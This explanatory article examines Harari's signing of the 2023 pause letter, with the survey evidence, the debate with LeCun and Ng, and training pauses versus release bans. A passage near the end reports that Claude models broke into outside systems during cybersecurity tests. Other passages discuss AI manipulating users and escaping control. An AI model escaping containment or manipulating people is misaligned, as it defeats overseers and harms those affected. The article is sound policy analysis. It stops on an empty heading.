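# Yuval Noah Harari and the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training

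## What the pause letter asked and what Harari's signature shows

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian, a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the author of *Sapiens* and *Homo Deus*. Before *Sapiens* made him famous in 2014, he was known mainly as a scholar of medieval military history, according to The Week's *India can't afford to leave AI to Chinese or Americans* (2025). In March 2023 he signed an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

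The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation that campaigns on large-scale risks from new technologies. Fortune (2023) reported that it dates from 2014 and that its founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, one of the creators of Skype. FLI's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) set the threshold for the pause at GPT-4, which the company OpenAI had released on 14 March. GPT-4 is a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

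Much of the later argument depends on the difference between training a model and releasing it. Training is the computation that builds the model. Release, also called deployment, is when the developer makes the finished model available to the public. Many months can pass between the two. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired, for its article *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, that the company had spent more than six months working on the safety of GPT-4 after training it. FLI asked only for a halt to training. Read literally, its letter would have allowed a laboratory to release a stronger model it had already built.

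### The demand

Before calling for the pause, FLI asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, and whether they should automate even the fulfilling jobs, build nonhuman minds that might replace them, or risk losing control of their civilisation. It added that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions.

The letter called on "all AI labs" to pause and said the pause should include "all key actors". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023, says the call concerned only the small number of developers capable of training anything larger than GPT-4.

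The letter asked those developers to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but it did not define that phrase. In the FAQ, FLI proposed using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in for power, so that a pause could cover every run above some limit, but it named no figure. Computation is a practical measure because a laboratory knows roughly how much it will use before a run begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. There was also some early confusion about which models the pause would cover. Wired quoted a version of the demand that described GPT-5 as already in training. The letter on FLI's website does not include those words, and OpenAI told the magazine that it was not training GPT-5 at the time.

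FLI asked for a pause of "at least 6 months", so six months was a minimum. Elsewhere in the letter, it said developers should build powerful AI systems only once there is good reason for confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, with greater confidence required for systems with greater potential effects. This rule has no end date, and laboratories might fail to meet it for years. A person could therefore sign to support either a six-month pause or an open-ended test, and the text gives grounds for both readings. FLI conceded in the FAQ that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than six months.

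FLI wrote that the pause should be "public and verifiable" but did not explain how to verify it, an omission Wired pointed out immediately. The closest thing to a method in the letter is a separate proposal to track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, which might let an outsider notice a big training run. But FLI listed tracking among the institutions still to be built, so at the start of a pause outsiders would have had little evidence of compliance beyond the laboratories' word.

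FLI called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. It did not say which governments, under what law, or how long they should wait before acting. Wired thought it unlikely that any government would act within six months.

The letter asked laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a footnote, FLI cited the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, as precedent for this standard, but the passage it quoted requires only that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk", which is a much weaker standard. The letter also asked researchers to concentrate on making existing systems more accurate, transparent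 and reliable. Developers were to work with policymakers on new regulatory authorities, watermarks for synthetic content, auditing and certification, liability for harm that AI causes, public funding for safety research, and institutions able to handle the economic and political disruption.

The letter says its request "does not mean a pause on AI development in general". FLI's FAQ also exempts systems already on the market, so the public could have kept using GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the letter, said in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that some people mistook it for a ban on AI research.

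### The order of events

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4. On 24 March The New York Times published an essay on AI by Harari and the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. All three signed the letter. Fortune covered the essay the same afternoon in *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’* (Mollman, 2023).

Wide press coverage of the letter came several days later. One early report, *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023), went online at 12:01 a.m. in New York on 29 March, when it was still 28 March in California. FLI had circulated the letter under embargo. FLI says that, before it was ready to publish widely, someone shared the text on social media and some people maliciously added false names to the list of signatories.

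These dates are a reason not to treat the essay as Harari's explanation of the letter. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) never mentions the letter or proposes a six-month pause. It calls on world leaders to respond, and says the first step is to "buy time". The omission is weak evidence of anything, because the letter was not yet news and it is unclear whether Harari had signed it when the essay went to print. He may well have known of it, since *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before the letter was published. The essay is good evidence of what Harari thought the week it appeared, but not of what he thought of the letter's particular terms.

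The best available count of the letter's signatures is 31,810, from the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) own page in August 2026. Fortune's first report gave a figure of more than 1,100, and a copy of the letter that FLI produced on 5 May 2023 has 27,565. Struckman and Kupiec wrote of more than 50,000 signatures in under two months, nearly double FLI's number for the same period. Utopia Fest, an Israeli festival, gave 33,709 for December 2023, which is higher than FLI's later total. FLI invites people to report signatures added in error, and removing them may account for the difference.

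### What a signature proves

There is little reason to doubt that Harari signed the letter. The Future of Life Institute named him in its newsletter when it announced the letter. His name is sixth on the list in the May 2023 copy, after three computer scientists and two technology entrepreneurs. After false names appeared on the list, the institute said that everyone at the top was genuine.

Harari almost certainly did not help to write the letter. Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote it in consultation with Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several organisations that work on AI. According to FLI, the other signatories learned of the letter only when they were asked to sign the finished text. Harari's signature therefore shows that he was willing to support a public call for slowing down, but not which clauses persuaded him or whether he would have chosen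 a six-month pause, or a pause on training, if he had drafted the letter himself.

Other people signed the letter without agreeing with all of it. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Wired that he disagreed with parts of the letter and was not personally worried about existential dangers. He signed because he wanted people to gain experience with one model before companies raced to build the next. Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University signed, then asked FLI to remove his name a day later, as scientists began to argue over which demands would be best.

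Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who were taking a course at MIT, looked at the question more systematically that spring. They wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory with an MIT connection, sending 143 emails and receiving 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 signatories and offered online forms to people who had no time to talk. The sample is small and self-selected, as they acknowledge, and at least one of the people they quote, a former Microsoft executive, had not signed the letter.

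Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several doubted that it was realistic or even the right step. Most did not share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but expected the famous names to give the letter public impact. At the other extreme, the software researcher James Koppel thought nobody could safely develop systems beyond GPT-4, which goes further than anything FLI had asked for.

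Struckman and Kupiec found that the signatories wanted to reach developers, regulators and the public, even if they did not expect a pause. Some hoped to help developers who wanted to be careful but feared losing ground to competitors. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for caution. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, had regulators in mind because he thought that they, rather than a thousand signatures, would make a difference. Joe Kwon, who works on making AI models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be content if the letter drew public attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed. Every signatory Struckman and Kupiec heard from agreed that AI development was moving too fast.

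A signature on this letter is therefore good evidence that the person wanted AI to slow down, but rather poor evidence that they wanted this particular pause. It is harder to say whether this holds for Harari, because most of the study's contributors were scientists or technologists who worked with AI, and he is neither. Nothing suggests that he took part. Struckman and Kupiec do not name him among the contributors they thank, though some contributors remained anonymous, so his participation can't be ruled out entirely. They quote him in a passage about lost jobs, but from an article he published in 2017.

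### Harari's own account

The most promising source for Harari's reasons is an interview he gave to the British newspaper The Telegraph in April 2023, about a month after the letter. Two Argentine newspapers reported on it at some length. In La Voz's version, Harari warns that AI threatens democracies in particular, because they depend on public conversation, and argues that regulating AI is the job of governments. The journalist makes the link to the letter, writing that Harari was so worried that he had signed it the month before. El Cronista also mentions the signature as background. Neither newspaper quotes Harari on the six-month pause, on training models, or on why he signed.

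One of Harari's remarks does come very close to the FLI letter's complaint about "unelected tech leaders". He told The Telegraph that nobody elected Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the other heads of large technology companies, that they represent only their shareholders, and that there is no reason to trust them. Musk also signed the letter, and his name is two places above Harari's on the list, so signing a joint letter is little evidence that the signatories trust one another.

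In *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, a speech to the Frontiers Forum science conference in the same month, Harari (2023) called on governments to ban the release of powerful new AI tools until developers had made them safe. He said that he was not asking for an end to research. He did not mention the letter he had signed, which called for a pause in training rather than a ban on release.

In a post on his own website, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio explained that he had signed to alert the public to the need to slow an acceleration he had not expected, and that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier. No comparable statement by Harari has come to light, so his reasons for signing have to be inferred from what he argued in the same weeks, most fully in the New York Times essay.

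## The reasons Harari gave for slowing AI down

Harari's public case in the spring of 2023 rested on five claims. Many experts think AI could be catastrophic. A machine that has mastered language can manipulate people without needing robots or consciousness. Social media has already shown how much harm a far simpler kind of AI can do. Democracies need years to understand a new technology and may not survive a serious mistake with this one. And slowing down would not let dictatorships win.

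He set out most of this with Harris and Raskin in the New York Times essay, and returned to the claim about language in *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system* (2023), an essay for The Economist. He also defended his views against Yann LeCun, a winner of computer science's Turing Award who then directed AI research at Meta, in *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence* (Grallet and Pons, 2023), a joint interview for the French magazine Le Point.

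### Expert estimates of the risk

Harari and colleagues open their New York Times essay by asking whether you would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it put the chance of a fatal crash at 10%. They then cite a 2022 survey of more than 700 researchers and write that half of them saw at least a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. They argue that technology companies are racing to put all of humanity on that plane.

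The figures come from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two large machine-learning conferences in 2021 and received 738 replies, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. To fit in more questions, it put many of them to only a random subset of respondents.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, examined the survey's raw data for the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. Only 149 people answered the question about the chance that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Another 162 answered a narrower question, about the same outcome coming from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and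 their median was 10%. The essay's figure therefore matches only the narrower question. Its description of the respondents as researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" is also loose, since AI Impacts invited conference authors regardless of employer, and some were students.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, pointed out that only 81 of the 162 people had put the probability at 10% or higher. Weiss-Blatt quoted that count and called on The New York Times to publish a correction. She also objected that the questions had no time limit and that much of AI Impacts' money came from organisations already worried about AI and extinction. FLI had funded AI Impacts in the past.

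Mitchell's count is useful, but a small number of answers doesn't by itself invalidate a survey. If the 162 answers were a random sample from a larger group, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Katja Grace, who led the survey, defended its methods along similar lines in *FAQ* (2025), explaining that the survey assigned questions at random and that people rarely skipped one. In the 2023 survey, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

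Everyone also got a question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2022, 559 people answered it, and 48% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. A quarter put the chance at zero. The essay's "half" was therefore roughly right for this larger group, though the question was vaguer.

The more serious doubt is that 83% did not reply, and worried researchers may have been more likely to take part. Grace's best evidence against this comes from the 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5%, as the whole group. A committed minority is therefore unlikely to have produced the result.

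For that survey, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 authors from six publication venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

| Outcome in the question | Answers in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Share giving at least 10% in 2023 |
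|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 149 | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | 162 | 661 | 51% |
| The same, from AI within 100 years | Not asked | 655 | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects of AI that beats humans at every task | 559 | 2,704 | 38% |

A larger sample does not make the guesses any better. In both years, respondents rated extinction from losing control of AI as more likely than extinction from AI in general, which is impossible because the first is one form of the second. Grace accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent and that it is unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that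 some questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Other groups give much lower estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which people with strong forecasting records put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, against 3% for AI experts.

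The comparison with an aeroplane fails here because engineers can estimate the risk of a crash from tests and earlier flights, while AI researchers have no such record for extinction. Some experts still give high estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger, of the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%. But Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cautions that nobody has a scientific way to work out such odds. The estimates are good evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, but not of how large it is.

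Not everyone who sees a danger in AI wants to slow it down. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. Harari and his co-authors used AI researchers' fears to argue for slowing down, but researchers are split on whether to do so.

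### Language without robots or consciousness

The claim about language comes more from Harari's work as a historian. He calls language the "operating system" of human culture because laws, money, religions and nations depend on stories that people tell and believe. In his speech to the Frontiers Forum, he cited human rights, which are not written in anyone's DNA, and money, more than 90% of which is only electronic information. A machine that can produce convincing language could therefore change these institutions without touching anything physical.

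Harari thought AI could threaten people without becoming conscious or learning to move around the world, though he said science fiction usually assumes it must do both first. In April 2023 he thought it was far from doing either. His example was Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google dismissed after he claimed in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Harari thought the claim was most probably false, but he was interested that Lemoine had risked and lost a well-paid job for the sake of a chatbot.

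In the Le Point debate he described how this could affect politics. People come to trust an AI assistant because it serves them well 95% of the time, and occasionally it nudges their political views in a direction chosen by its developers. The AI in this scenario has no aims of its own, so the argument does not depend on machines rebelling.

A large experiment supports part of Harari's argument. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied almost 77,000 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. They found that discussing an issue with a model changed people's views, compared with those of people who had not done so. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also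 tended to make their statements less accurate.

The result fits Harari's general claim better than his account of the mechanism. He had warned that the longer we talk with a bot, the more it learns about us and the more precisely it can shape its message. In the experiment, tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less than training and instructions. The most persuasive models worked mainly by including many factual claims, a worrying number of which were wrong, rather than through intimacy. A single study of short conversations can't rule out that months of attachment to a chatbot would have a stronger effect.

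The participants had also agreed to have the conversation. When the economist Pierre Lemieux discussed Harari's Economist essay on Econlib, a reader objected that "attention is scarce, not text", and asked how a bot would get anyone to listen to it. Another reader replied that scammers already get people's attention by texting "wrong" numbers and chatting for weeks. The objection is strong against Harari's warnings about mass automated propaganda, but much weaker against his warning about a trusted assistant, which people consult by choice.

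Harari had asked readers of The Economist to imagine what mass-produced political content and fake news might do to the 2024 American presidential race. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined known uses of AI that Wired had collected from that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases, and judged that people could have made the deceptive material cheaply without AI. This counts against the idea that AI was about to overwhelm elections, but it is not conclusive, because a collection of public fakes leaves out private conversations with chatbots. Harari and his co-authors had also given a later date for their boldest suggestion, that humans might no longer run the presidential race by 2028.

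LeCun expected people to adapt. He told Le Point that some of his colleagues at New York University had found in a study that mostly people of about 65 clicked on outrageous clickbait, while those who grew up with the internet were more sceptical. He also wanted AI systems to be open so that many people could check them, as volunteers check Wikipedia.

### Social media as a first encounter

Harari and his co-authors call social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, and say that humanity lost. The algorithms behind news feeds only chose which existing posts people saw, by predicting what would hold their attention. Harari and his co-authors still blame them for increasing polarisation, damaging mental health and unravelling democracy. They ask why, if such primitive AI did all this, anyone should expect a better result from AI that can write the posts itself.

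LeCun replied that Harari's picture of Facebook would have been accurate in about 2015. He said the company had tried to maximise engagement, users were unhappy with the result, and Facebook completely changed its ranking. He thought technology should develop this way: you release something, measure its effects, and "if the effects are bad, you correct". He said AI had since become part of the solution because it could detect hate speech.

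LeCun worked for the company he was defending, but he also conceded a good deal, since Facebook made the correction only after the feed had been doing harm. Harari answered that changing an algorithm does not undo what it has already done. He said that Donald Trump had won the presidency partly because of such algorithms, and that nobody could "un-elect" him or reverse the changes he had made to America and the world.

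The general point about irreversibility is sound, but the example is weaker. Harari offered no evidence in the debate that algorithms had decided the election, and Americans voted Trump out in 2020 before returning him in 2024. Weiss-Blatt had already accused Harris and Raskin of treating social media as the proven cause of social harms when the research was inconclusive. LeCun wondered whether disagreement over basic facts was new or whether modern communication had only made it more visible. But Harari's argument can rest on a weaker claim than the essay makes, and it does not depend on Facebook having decided an election. If a technology can spread through a society faster than anyone can measure its effects, correcting it afterwards may come too late.

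### Time for democracies to learn

LeCun then told a story that Harari used against him. Several years earlier, LeCun said, Facebook had asked democratic governments to define acceptable content on social networks, because it did not think it had the legitimacy to decide for society. Almost nobody answered. The Trump administration pointed to the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Only the French government discussed the question, and no law resulted. LeCun blamed some of the troubles of recent decades on governments that react slowly.

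Harari answered that the story "shows that society needs time". He said governments had failed to respond because they did not yet understand what social media would do. He argued that societies, especially democracies, normally take decades to understand a change and make up their minds, so developers should slow down until society could identify the dangers of AI and decide what to do about them.

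It was a good reply, though the story does not clearly favour delay. Governments had years to act on social media and mostly did not, so extra time helps only if somebody has a reason to use it. The six months in the pause letter would also be far too short by Harari's own estimate of decades. Governments came to understand social media largely because people were using it, and if societies learn about a technology mainly by living with it, delaying its release may delay the learning too. Harari's Economist essay suggests a way round this, an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration that could require tests before everyone is exposed. Lemieux thought this dangerous because a state with control over AI might turn it against disobedient citizens instead of protecting them.

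Harari argued that mistakes with AI might be too large for people to learn from them as they had before. In his account, people did not know how to build a good industrial society, and on the way they tried Nazism and Soviet communism and fought two world wars. They learned, but ruined hundreds of millions of lives in the process. He thought humanity might not recover from a totalitarian regime built on AI or from a third world war.

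LeCun argued that the same could be said of every technological revolution. He said the printing press tore European society apart in the 16th century by spreading religious division, but also brought the Enlightenment, science and democracy. Harari accepted this history and added that printing had also fuelled imperialism and wars of religion. But he said printing had never been powerful enough to destroy humanity, while another round of religious wars, fought with AI and nuclear bombs, might destroy it.

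That example relies heavily on nuclear bombs, which have existed since 1945. Harari told Le Point that humanity survived the 20th century only because its technology was not powerful enough to destroy it. In his Frontiers Forum speech the month before, he had said that nuclear technology could destroy civilisation, and that countries had rebuilt the international order to prevent this. The speech supports his case better, because it suggests that people can survive a very dangerous technology if they build institutions to control it, which takes time.

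Harari also worried about how quickly AI would change work. He did not expect it to leave too few jobs in the long run, but he feared the transition, noting that Germany had only four years of high unemployment after the crash of 1929 before Hitler came to power. LeCun expected a gradual transition over 10 or 15 years, because a technology can change the economy only as fast as people learn to use it. If LeCun is right, society will get some of the time Harari wanted, at least for jobs, without anyone slowing AI down.

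Harari put the demand most directly on 24 May 2023, in a public conversation with Bengio. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future* (2023) quotes him as calling AI an existential risk and saying that "what we need most of all is time". He said there would be no second chance after another failed experiment. Bengio, more cautiously, said he did not know whether machines as intelligent as people were a few years or decades away, and thought this uncertainty was a reason to prepare for the worst. His argument is easier to defend than Harari's because it does not depend on predicting disaster.

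### Competition with dictatorships

One objection to slowing AI down is that China or another authoritarian state might not do the same. Harari, Harris and Raskin reply that the uncontrolled spread of AI could itself be the reason the West loses. Harari explained why in his Frontiers Forum speech. He argued that democracies depend on public conversation and dictatorships do not, so if AI filled public life with fake people and false stories, an authoritarian government could contain the chaos more easily. A democracy that waited until then to regulate AI might be unable to hold the public conversation it needed to do so.

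This is a reasonable argument against flooding your own society with AI, but it leaves out what a rival might gain in the meantime. A country could protect its public debate and still fall behind in weapons, science or industry. Harari himself illustrated this risk in replying to LeCun, who had predicted that countries which use AI to control people would fall behind, as the Ottoman Empire did after prohibiting printing. Harari called this wishful thinking. He said the Nazis had been ahead of the West in rockets and jet aircraft, and that Germany defeated France in 1940 although the economic balance favoured France and Britain. If dictatorships can win through better technology, a democracy has reason to fear slowing down alone.

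Harari had worried about this kind of competition for years. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018), he warned that AI could erase many of democracy's practical advantages. At Davos two years later, he appealed to both the United States and China. Axios' *How AI, surveillance and biometrics could converge in a tech arms race* (2020) quotes his warning that once an arms race begins, "the arms race logic takes over". An agreement between the rivals would largely answer the objection, but the New York Times essay does not explain how to reach one.

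Harari also says in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* that dictators have their own reason to be careful, because dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies to a takeover by algorithms. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. This seems to conflict with his claim that authoritarian regimes cope better with AI, but the two dangers differ. A regime might be good at suppressing public chaos and bad at noticing that an AI was manipulating its ruler. This weakness might persuade a dictator to accept limits, but democracies could hardly rely on that.

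### The case without the survey figure

Harari's argument does not depend on the survey's 10% chance of extinction, though that is its most memorable number. The claim that democracies learn slowly would still support a delay, provided that some of AI's harms are hard to reverse and that governments use the time to prepare. The claim about language describes a plausible way for such harm to happen, and the persuasion experiment gives it some support. Social media is an example of correction arriving late, even if the essay overstates what the algorithms did. The claim about dictatorships answers an objection to delay but gives little reason to slow down by itself. It is a reason to avoid careless use of AI at home, but a democracy that held back its own most advanced AI would still need its rivals to do the same.

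## Pausing training or delaying release

The letter Harari signed called for a pause in training. After it appeared, in his Frontiers Forum speech of April 2023, he instead asked governments to ban the release of "any more revolutionary AI tools" until they were safe, while research continued. He compared this with the rules for drug companies, which cannot sell a new medicine without rigorous safety checks.

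He was more explicit in July at AI for Good, a summit run by the United Nations' telecommunications agency. The Sociable's *While we are learning to use AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that the crucial thing was to "slow down deployment — not development". This was partly because he thought it very difficult to stop development, since even people who know the dangers don't want to be left behind.

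The two proposals hardly overlap, as these four cases show:

| What a laboratory wants to do | Under the pause letter | Under Harari's release ban |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model more powerful than GPT-4 | Not during the pause | Allowed |
| Release a more powerful model it has already trained | Allowed | Not until it is safe |
| Use that model only inside the company | Allowed | Allowed |
| Release a new tool no more powerful than GPT-4 | Allowed | Depends on whether the tool is "revolutionary" |

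Which rule is better depends on the harm you want to prevent. Most of the harms Harari described in 2023 occur only when AI reaches many people. At AI for Good, he warned that companies could now create billions of fake people, which would do to society what fake money threatens to do to the financial system. A chatbot that nobody outside the laboratory can use does not do this, so release is the right point to intervene for these harms.

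Release is also easier to police than training, because a new product is public and a training run takes place inside a data centre. And a country can control what companies offer its citizens without waiting for the rest of the world. Harari made this point at the Frontiers Forum about a narrower rule, that an AI must disclose that it is an AI. He said the EU or the United States could adopt it even if authoritarian regimes refused. Some campaigners were already trying to stop releases under existing law. The Future of Life Institute noted that, in the same week as its letter, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases.

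A release rule does much less to prevent people from losing control of an AI, because that could happen before release. In April, Harari called a ban on release "the first step", which allowed for further measures against this risk, but he did not say what the next step would be.

### The virus in the laboratory

Harari compared AI with a virus to explain the difference between development and release. At the Frontiers Forum he said that a biotech laboratory can't release a new virus to impress its shareholders, but can research viruses without releasing them. At AI for Good he said that keeping a very dangerous virus, or a very sophisticated AI, in the laboratory was less dangerous and left "a margin of safety".

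The comparison works less well for a model that a company uses only internally. A virus in a freezer does nothing, but a company can use an unreleased model to write software, advise managers or help build the next model. Harari had said in April that AI differs from nuclear weapons because "AI can produce more powerful AI". If that is the danger, it arises inside the laboratory, and a rule that covers only release would not address it. Blake Lemoine, too, became attached to LaMDA while working on it inside Google.

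A ban on release until a model is safe works best for a model whose weights the company publishes. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers. The developer can't recall those copies, so it may be unable to correct a mistake. The ban is less urgent for a model that people can reach only through the company's servers, because the company can withdraw the model. A good release rule would therefore be stricter about published weights than about a chatbot on a website. Harari did not draw this distinction in either speech.

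A release rule is weakest against a model that escapes its test environment before release. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A rule like Harari's makes such tests more important, because it requires developers to test a model before release, but it doesn't specify how to contain them.

Real virus laboratories have containment rules, and scientists sometimes decide not to do an experiment. The Future of Life Institute's precedent for the pause was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. According to the institute, scientists had halted experiments with the technique because of the possible hazards, and the conference prohibited some experiments and designed rules for doing others safely. Harari's comparison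 therefore supports controls on research as well as release, which brings it closer to the letter than he seems to have intended.

His later description of AI also fits the comparison badly, because a virus in a laboratory cannot think of a way out. In *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview for El País, Jiménez Barca (2026) quotes him as saying that AI is an agent that makes decisions and has ideas of its own, and that an AI weapon could invent a new weapon.

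### Agreement and disagreement with LeCun and Ng

On whether to stop training, Harari's speeches were closer to the views of some of the letter's best-known opponents, including LeCun, than to the letter he had signed. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, discussed the proposed pause with LeCun soon after FLI published the letter. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun said that a delay in research and development "smacks me of a new wave of obscurantism", and that it would reduce the knowledge people need to make AI safer. But he was "all for regulating products that get in the hands of people", as governments do with drugs, aeroplanes and cars. Harari also used drugs and cars as examples.

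LeCun's distinction between research and products is less clear than it sounds. He said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development and no longer research, and that whether to stop product development was "a question". He does not seem to rule out some control over the training runs that worried FLI, although he then spoke only of regulating what companies offer the public.

LeCun and Harari still disagreed, mainly about whether developers should have to show that a tool was safe before releasing it to the public. Harari thought they should, while LeCun wanted them to deploy it, perhaps on a small scale, and stop if they found real harm. LeCun pointed out that the first cars had poor brakes and no safety belts, and that people improved the brakes and added belts over time. Ng also favoured releasing AI gradually, in controlled conditions, so that developers could monitor and reduce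 harm.

A small trial can find faults that show up quickly in a few users, but it is a poor way to learn what happens when millions of people form attachments to chatbots or when fake people fill public debate, because those effects may appear only at scale. Harari's alternative was for people to understand AI's likely impact on society, culture, psychology and the economy before deploying it. But researchers can't observe those large-scale effects in a laboratory either, so it is unclear how much they could learn without releasing the AI to at least some users.

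They also disagreed about how dangerous AI might become. Ng accepted the rules made at Asilomar because a pathogen could realistically escape and no government could switch it off afterwards. He thought an AI escaping and outwitting billions of people was implausible "for decades or maybe centuries", and that governments could make companies shut down their servers if something went wrong. Harari had told the Frontiers Forum that nobody knew how to "pull the plug" any more.

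Ng was right about the servers, but his argument does not cover published weights, which can run anywhere. His timescale of perhaps 30 or 50 more years of progress before AI could match human intelligence also looks too long now. By October 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected it within five to ten years, according to The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*.

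### Objections to the pause

Even people who thought AI needed more control doubted that laboratories could carry out the pause. Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*, reports that a podcast host asked Google's Sundar Pichai why he couldn't email his engineers and tell them to stop. Pichai answered that this would mean little if others carried on, and that there was no effective way to pause without governments. He favoured regulation and thought the spirit of the letter was good. Ng agreed that a voluntary pause was impractical, but thought a government ban would be even worse, because officials would be slowing a technology they did not fully understand.

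FLI believed that the laboratories would like to pause but felt pressure to keep up with one another, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure. This is plausible. OpenAI had already written, in a statement that Mollman quotes, that it might at some point be important for the most advanced projects to get independent review before training, and to agree to limit how fast they increased computing power. But a commitment removes the pressure only if each company believes the others will keep it, and FLI had not explained how anyone would check.

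Hassabis raised the problems of China, monitoring, and hardware accumulation. FLI replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody would win by building powerful systems they could not control. The first argument holds for a six-month pause, but six months was only the minimum, and the argument weakens the longer the pause lasts.

On monitoring, FLI could point only to its proposals for limiting and tracking computing power, and neither was ready in March 2023.

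FLI's FAQ has no answer to the problem of hardware accumulating during a pause. If companies keep buying chips, they can start much larger training runs when the pause ends, and AI may then advance in one big jump instead of several smaller steps, which would be harder for society to adapt to. OpenAI's suggestion of limiting the growth of computing power deals with this better than a pause does, because it slows the whole process and has no fixed end date. A release ban has a similar problem to a pause, because laboratories could keep improving models in private and the public would then encounter the result all at once.

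No laboratory paused. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that the letter had no impact on the pace of the industry. In September 2023, when the six months were up, Max Tegmark said that his main aim had been to make the discussion legitimate. Pichai had similarly called the letter a "conversation starter". Tegmark may have been honest about his own priorities, but the Future of Life Institute's FAQ had said at the time that its "central hope" was for the companies to pause and coordinate on how to proceed more safely, though it also expected the letter to build political will.

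### From release to development

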